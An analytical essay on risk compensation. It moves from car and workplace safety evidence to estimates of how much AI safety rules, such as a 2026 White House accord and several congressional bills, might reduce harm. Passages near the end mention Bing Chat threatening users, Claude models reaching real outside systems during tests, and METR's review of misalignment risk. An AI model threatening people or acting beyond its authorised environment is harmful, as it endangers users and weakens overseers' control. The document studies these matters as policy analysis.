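When protected people take more risk, they can harm themselves or others. If a seat belt is 42 per cent effective and new wearers have 10 per cent more crashes, they lose only about 14 per cent of the benefit, because the belt also protects them in the extra crashes. The belt does not protect pedestrians and cyclists, so the number of them killed by these drivers rises by the full 10 per cent.

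Extra deaths outside cars cancel more of the benefit where more people walk and cycle. In the United States around 1990, about one pedestrian or cyclist was killed for every five vehicle occupants killed, so the extra deaths would cancel another 5 per cent of the benefit, for a total offset share of about 0.19. In Britain in 1982, about 0.8 pedestrians or cyclists were killed for each car occupant killed, so the same change in driving would cancel another 19 per cent, for a total of about 0.33. An offset share measured on American roads may therefore be too low for a country where more people walk.

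The direct evidence on whether belt laws shift harm to people outside cars is mixed. Vrolix lists many studies that link the laws to more deaths or injuries among these people. In one, pedestrian deaths rose by 8.7 per cent and cyclist deaths by 14.3 per cent in American states with secondary laws. Some others compared states at a single date, which can make belts look harmful. Studies that followed the same states over time mostly found no clear rise, but they could easily have missed a small one. If the offset for car occupants were 0.2, new wearers would have about 14 per cent more crashes. An American primary belt law persuaded only about 22 people in 100 to buckle up, so deaths outside cars would rise by only 3 per cent.

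Anti-lock brakes seem to have moved harm in the opposite direction, from people outside the car to its occupants. In an American study that Vrolix describes, cars with these brakes were involved in significantly fewer crashes that killed pedestrians, cyclists or people in other vehicles, but crashes that killed their own occupants rose by 24 per cent. Matthes (2013) found in German accident data that anti-lock brakes and stability control reduce the damage when another driver causes the accident. Matthes argues that buyers ignore this benefit to others, so too few people would choose these devices without regulation. Counting only deaths inside the cars would make anti-lock brakes look worse than they were.

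### A range for the offset share

| Kind of measure | Examples | Reasonable range | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do not notice it | Door beams, collapsible steering columns | 0 to 0.05 | Strong: nobody has measured a response, and there is no obvious way for one to arise |
| People notice it, but it only helps in a crash | Belts, airbags, helmets | 0 to 0.3, probably about 0.1 | Fairly strong against a large offset, weak on the exact figure |
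| People notice it, and it helps them avoid a crash | Brakes, tyres, cruise control | 0.2 to 1 | Weak: one random trial, small experiments and conflicting crash records |

These ranges are judgements, not calculations, and they cover harm to everyone, not just to the protected person. The figure of 0.1 for belts and similar equipment is the top of Evans's range. The upper limit of 0.3 comes from the British belt law and allows for the fact that risk-taking may have caused nearly all of the shortfall there. For brakes and similar equipment, 0.74 is the most precise experimental result, but it measures gaps in traffic rather than injuries. Evidence from road lighting suggests that the figure can be much lower.

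For a new measure that nobody has tested, a defensible estimate of the share of the safety benefit lost to riskier behaviour is 0 to 0.5, with 0.2 as a central guess. There is good reason to expect some loss, because people demonstrably take more risk with some kinds of protection. The evidence against a complete offset is much stronger, since it would require deaths per hour of driving to have stayed level for a century.

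## What size of benefit to expect from AI safety rules

Nobody has measured how much any AI safety rule reduces harm. The rules are new or still proposals, so any estimate has to rely on evidence from cars, workplaces and aviation. The best studies in those areas usually found that a single rule or inspection cut the deaths or injuries they measured by less than a tenth. Whether AI rules will do better depends on how closely they resemble the older ones, what AI companies would do without them, and whether the companies respond to safer methods by taking more risk.

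### The rules in December 2026

The main federal measure in the United States is voluntary and carries no penalties. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) names the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, though some lists name SpaceX, xAI's parent company, instead of xAI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes the four layers each company promises: internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee.

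According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the companies agreed that each would form its safety team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. They set no date for the auditors to finish.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, but their other provisions differ.

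- The MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before it releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties without anyone intending it. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
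- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The version introduced in July relied on audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

None of the three would override stronger state laws. In 2025, California and New York passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.

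The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, list 15 measures that help governments learn about AI risks, such as registering models and reporting incidents. They found that in February 2025 the EU had nine of these fully in place and the United States had one.

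### The nearest counterparts

Most of these rules have a precedent in an older industry, and researchers have tried to measure the effect of some of those precedents.

| AI rule | Nearest counterpart | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the company (accord) | OSHA inspection that ended without a penalty | No detectable effect on injuries, 1979–85 |
| Government evaluators inside companies (SAFE AI Act) | Four federal inspections a year at every underground coal mine, from 1969 | Death rate fell by about half in five years, partly for other reasons |
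| Approval before release (MONITOR Act) | Stricter FAA requirements for commuter airlines, 1978 | Deaths per boarding fell by more than half, partly because of new aircraft |
| Liability for harm to third parties (SAFE AI Act) | Workers' compensation | Deaths at work perhaps 17 to 25 per cent lower |
| Limits on the growth of capabilities (SAFE AI Act) | National speed limit of 1974 | Death rate fell by 14 per cent that year, when the oil crisis also cut driving |
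| Published plans and incident reports (state laws, EU, FRONTIER Act) | Confidential near-miss reports in aviation | Nobody has measured the effect |

The largest effects in the table are also among the least certain. Both falls of about half come from comparing deaths before and after a law, in industries that were also changing in other ways. OSHA's inspection lottery was a much better test, and the workplaces that inspectors visited had about 9 per cent fewer serious injuries. Commuter airlines became twice as safe after 1978, but that is not a good reason to expect AI licensing to halve harm.

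The accord's auditors have less power than OSHA inspectors, because the company hires them and pays no fine for what they find. But the figure in the table may be too pessimistic for these audits, because most OSHA inspections that ended without a penalty had found nothing serious to fix.

Outside reviewers already do some of this work, on varying terms. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed two sections of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), the company shared extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could still redact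 non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that it had done so. In both cases the company had some control over what was published, whereas an OSHA inspector can publish a citation without the employer's consent.

### What each side takes from history

Most safety rules achieve less than the ones requiring terrain warnings and collision-avoidance systems on airliners, which nearly eliminated two kinds of crash. Both dealt with a well-understood cause after a long series of similar accidents. People who want stricter AI rules tend to choose the industry with the best record as their model. Bauranov, for example, advised regulators of driverless taxis to copy aviation.

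The sceptics' better argument is that safety rules often add less than their supporters claim, because companies would have made some of the changes anyway. Their evidence that rules had no effect is weaker. Better data did not support Peltzman's 1975 finding that the car standards saved no lives. Henderson's chart of workplace deaths has no visible break at OSHA's creation, but it could not have shown a moderate effect.

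A more common objection in AI policy is that the harms remain unproven. Casper and colleagues collect examples of this objection. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed an earlier state bill in 2024 and said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants lawmakers to keep the existing rules unchanged until they understand what risks AI poses beyond those of ordinary computer systems.

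Casper and colleagues reply that a demand for strong evidence favours inaction, because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and some give no warning. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it broke apart in 1986, and those successes led engineers to neglect safety warnings.

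Casper and colleagues separate two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules govern how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, whereas a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to delay a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, since those produce the missing evidence.

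The history of the older industries supports this better than Casper and colleagues' examples do. The national survey of workplace injuries exists because of the 1970 act. NHTSA's census of fatal crashes, which began nine years after the first car safety act, let researchers estimate the effect of each safety device. Without the rules that created these records, people would still be judging whether the laws worked from a few yearly totals.

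Their case has two weak points. They call the downside of registration, some extra paperwork, practically negligible compared with the risks that AI poses to society, but it should be compared with the part of those risks that registration would remove, which may be small. They also argue that the rules would not burden developers much because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have publicly committed to the most demanding ones, but this would also mean that the rules change less at those companies. A cheap rule that makes everyone do what the leading firms already do increases uptake only a little, as with some of NHTSA's recent standards.

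Process rules could also make AI look more dangerous at first. The number of recorded AI incidents will probably rise when reporting becomes compulsory, just as large factories' recorded injury rates rose after OSHA fined companies for poor record-keeping.

### Safer methods and faster races

The largest doubt about AI rules concerns risk compensation by developers. AI companies compete directly with each other, unlike most drivers who speed up because they have better brakes. In 2022 Robert Trager and four co-authors set out a model of how competition affects safety improvements, which Modeling Cooperation explains in *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*.

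The model assumes that, at a given state of knowledge, a company can build a more capable system only by accepting a higher risk of disaster. A breakthrough in safety methods lowers the risk at every level of performance. If companies kept performance the same, risk would fall. But a more capable system is more likely to beat a rival's, so each company gives up some of the extra safety to improve performance, and must expect its rival to do the same.

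A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can cancel the whole benefit. Suppose two identical companies each try to maximise

own performance ÷ (own performance + rival's performance) × (1 − danger × own performance)

The first part is the chance of winning the market. The second is the chance of avoiding a disaster, where "danger" is the risk that each point of performance adds. When the two companies are level, raising performance by 1 per cent raises the chance of winning by half a per cent. It also lowers the chance of avoiding disaster by r ÷ (1 − r) per cent, where r is the risk of disaster. The company stops raising performance when the two effects are equal, at r = 1/3. This result doesn't depend on the danger per point, so each company accepts a one-in-three risk of disaster however safe its methods are.

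Only a limit on performance changes this. Trager and colleagues call this limit the performance boundary, the level beyond which further gains are too expensive to pursue. In the table, it is 20 points.

| Danger per point of performance | Performance chosen | Risk of disaster | Risk if performance had not changed | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 11.1 | 33% | 33% | – |
| 2% | 16.7 | 33% | 22% | 1 |
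| 1% | 20 (the boundary) | 20% | 11% | 0.40 |
| 0.5% | 20 (the boundary) | 10% | 6% | 0.16 |

A modest improvement in safety methods doesn't reduce the risk here, but a large one does, because the companies can't use all of it to raise performance. More careful companies accept less risk but stay further from the boundary. If each also lost as much from a disaster as it could gain from winning, it would accept a risk of one in seven. It would then use every improvement to raise performance until the danger per point fell to about 0.7 per cent. The model therefore implies, oddly, that small safety improvements help most when companies are reckless, because reckless companies are already at the boundary.

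In the model, if a law made every company adopt a safer method, they could offset some or all of the gain by raising performance. A law that capped the risk of disaster at 10 per cent would limit this, because a company with a safer method could raise performance only until the risk reached 10 per cent again. The cap works only if a regulator can measure the risk, which nobody can yet do reliably.

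Complete offset is a result of the simple formula, and other models give smaller offsets. Gan simulates three companies that divide their computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. When safety research becomes more productive, the companies race faster, which cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the safety gain. If a rule made every company raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the share spent on capability research would also rise, from 50 to 75 per cent. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if a common rule also set how much research each company could do. The main inputs, including the 75 per cent risk, are forecasters' judgements, so the model shows how racing could weaken a rule, not how much it will.

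Gan concludes that the White House accord will not slow the race, because it leaves each company free to set its own pace. One company acting alone would not slow it much either. If that company cut its capability research almost to nothing, the other two would only cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent.

Related models reach less uniform conclusions. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models competition between states, and finds that risk compensation can weaken or reverse a safety improvement when rivals are not yet using the riskiest technology. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models government subsidies for developers' computing power. Safety may rise or fall, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with extra computing. The paper finds that subsidising the less careful developer is often better, because the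 more careful one will not give up as much safety to compete.

### Evidence on developers and users

No one can run a trial on the leading AI companies, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a simplified AI race in pairs. In each round, players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved them forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

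The planned analysis found no difference in unsafe choices between the 60 and 90 per cent groups, and people's general willingness to take risks did not predict those choices. When an opponent made an unsafe choice, the odds that the player would do so in the next round rose by about 80 to 90 per cent. People who had fallen behind also took more risks than those who were ahead.

Players in a race took risks because of their rivals, as the models assume, but contrary to the models they barely responded to how dangerous those risks were. If companies behaved the same way, a safer method would not make them more reckless, because the danger was not holding them back. The evidence is thin, though. The researchers looked for the effect of the opponent only after their planned tests had failed, and the players risked only their own payoffs, whereas an AI disaster would mostly harm other people.

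Nearly all of Hedlund's conditions for risk compensation hold for AI developers. They notice when a safety method improves because they test their models. A disaster would affect them, though it would harm them much less than everyone else. They have a strong reason to trade any extra safety for capability, since a more capable model brings in customers. And under the accord, nobody else controls their pace. Requiring approval before release would limit that control, as air traffic control does for pilots. An offset share of 0.3 is therefore a better central guess for developers than the 0.2 suggested for untested measures in general.

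Whether users offset a safeguard's benefit by taking less care depends on the safeguard. Someone who never asks for help with a weapon won't notice a filter that blocks such requests, and has nothing to gain by changing behaviour. Greater accuracy is different, because people who trust a system can save time by checking it less. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored about 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for those who received correct advice. The study, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, shows that trained people can miss a system's mistakes. It doesn't show whether they check less as the system improves,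 so it can't be used to estimate an offset share.

### A worked estimate

The net-effect formula can combine these pieces into a range for the proportional cut in serious harm from advanced AI in a year. The example here is a binding law that requires the largest AI developers to pass outside tests, and fix any serious faults, before they release a model.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Measured or assumed |
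|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harm addressed | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 | Assumed |
| Added uptake | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | Assumed; belt laws added 0.11 to 0.55 |
| Effectiveness | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.42 | Measured for steering columns, air bags and belts; assumed for AI |
| Offset share | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Assumed; Gan's model gives 0.26 to 0.34 |
| Cut in harm | 0.1% | 2.1% | 16% | Calculated |

None of the inputs are based on measurements of AI harm. The share of harm addressed allows for smaller developers, foreign developers and faults that the tests would miss. For comparison, OSHA's standards covered the hazards behind somewhat less than half of workplace deaths. The added uptake is modest in the middle case because the leading companies already do some testing. The effectiveness figures come from successful safety equipment, and an AI test that finds a fault but not its cause could be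 less effective.

The middle result, about 2 per cent, is close to some estimates of how much OSHA's inspections and early standards reduced injuries overall. That is partly a coincidence, since other reasonable inputs would give 1 or 5 per cent. In the high case, even a law that covered 70 per cent of the harm and worked as well as seat belts would cut harm by only 16 per cent, because the factors multiply.

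The dispute over risk compensation affects the result less than uncertainty about added uptake does. With everything else at its middle value, lowering the offset share from 0.5 to 0.1 increases the cut from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent, while raising added uptake from 0.1 to 0.6 increases it from 0.7 to 4.2 per cent. It is therefore more important to find out what companies would have done without the law. The exception is complete offset, as in the simplified race, which would eliminate the benefit whatever the other figures were.

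The benefit of the accord alone is probably near the low end. Its signatories chose the commitments and face no penalty for breaking them, and several already had safety teams and outside reviewers. If the accord added 0.1 to uptake and the other factors had their middle values, it would cut harm by about 0.7 per cent.

A small percentage cut in expected harm can still be worth having. Suppose advanced AI has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion a year, and cutting it by 2 per cent would save $2 billion a year. The effects of separate rules also add up, as they did for cars. Ten rules that each removed 2.1 per cent of the remaining harm would together remove about 19 per cent.

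### What does not carry over

These figures depend on AI rules working roughly as car and workplace rules did. That is doubtful because AI differs in several ways, some of which could make the benefit larger and others smaller.

The first problem is that AI has no agreed accident rate comparable to road deaths per mile. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models got into real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did, found three of the incidents but missed a batch of transcripts that contained the fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

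Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about two per 100,000. Four in 481 million is less than one per 100 million, which is roughly 2,500 times lower, even though the models behaved no better. Both denominators are defensible, so a regulator could report a huge improvement just by switching from one to the other, much as combining two sources exaggerated the fall in American workplace deaths.

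Even if AI incidents were counted properly, there would be too few to detect a cut of 2.1 per cent, which would take about 35,000 incidents before the rule and as many after it. There may be no incidents of the worst harms to count. If the chance of a disaster were 45 per cent every year, there would still be about a one in 20 chance of five years without one. A period without disasters is therefore weak evidence that a rule has worked, or that it was unnecessary.

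The expected benefit is also smaller for rare and unprecedented harms, because regulators can't write a specific standard for a failure that nobody has seen. Airliners got terrain warnings only after many crews had flown into mountains. If the first serious AI failure is irreversible, learning from it comes too late. Reports of smaller incidents can help if small failures have the same causes as large ones, but workplace injuries and deaths often have different causes.

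The speed of AI development can make safety rules work sooner, but it can also make them outdated sooner. A new car standard takes decades to reach every driver, but an AI company can replace a model for all its users within days, so a rule that improves the model reaches them all at once. But a test written for one generation of models may be useless for the next. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would need 18 months. In the scenario that Gan uses, the final stage of AI development, from AI that automates programming work to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, takes just as long.

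The small number of companies is the best reason to hope for a benefit of more than 2 per cent. Most workplaces can expect to go decades without a visit from OSHA, but a regulator could keep staff permanently in all six companies that signed the accord, as the SAFE AI Act proposes. This makes coal mines a closer comparison than the average workplace. Permanent staff would raise uptake well above what OSHA achieves, and would make it harder to blame an accident on inspectors never having seen the hazard.

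The small number of AI companies also makes the effect harder to prove. OSHA's lottery needed thousands of workplaces, and a lottery among six companies would be too small to be useful. State laws will not provide a natural experiment as seat belt laws did, either. A company that changes its model to satisfy California will probably sell the same model in Texas, so states without a law would improve too.

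Outsiders also bear much of the harm from AI, so companies have less reason to pay for safety, as with collision avoidance in aircraft. A rule therefore brings more benefit, because less of the improvement would have happened without it. But if companies offset the rule by racing faster, that is also more harmful, because the outsiders exposed to the added risk get none of the profits.

METR's reviews show that it is already hard to tell what is keeping AI safe. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, was low in July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In its review of automated research, METR also judged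 catastrophic risk to be low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

If limited capability is the main protection, the absence of a catastrophe so far is little evidence of whether the accord, the state laws or the companies' own precautions work. Incidents would also probably increase without rules as models become more capable. If serious incidents would otherwise triple in a year, and a new law prevents a fifth of them, they will still rise to 2.4 times their earlier level, and a comparison of the two years will make the law look like a failure. For cars, the same kind of comparison would favor regulation, because road deaths per mile were falling long before the first federal standard.
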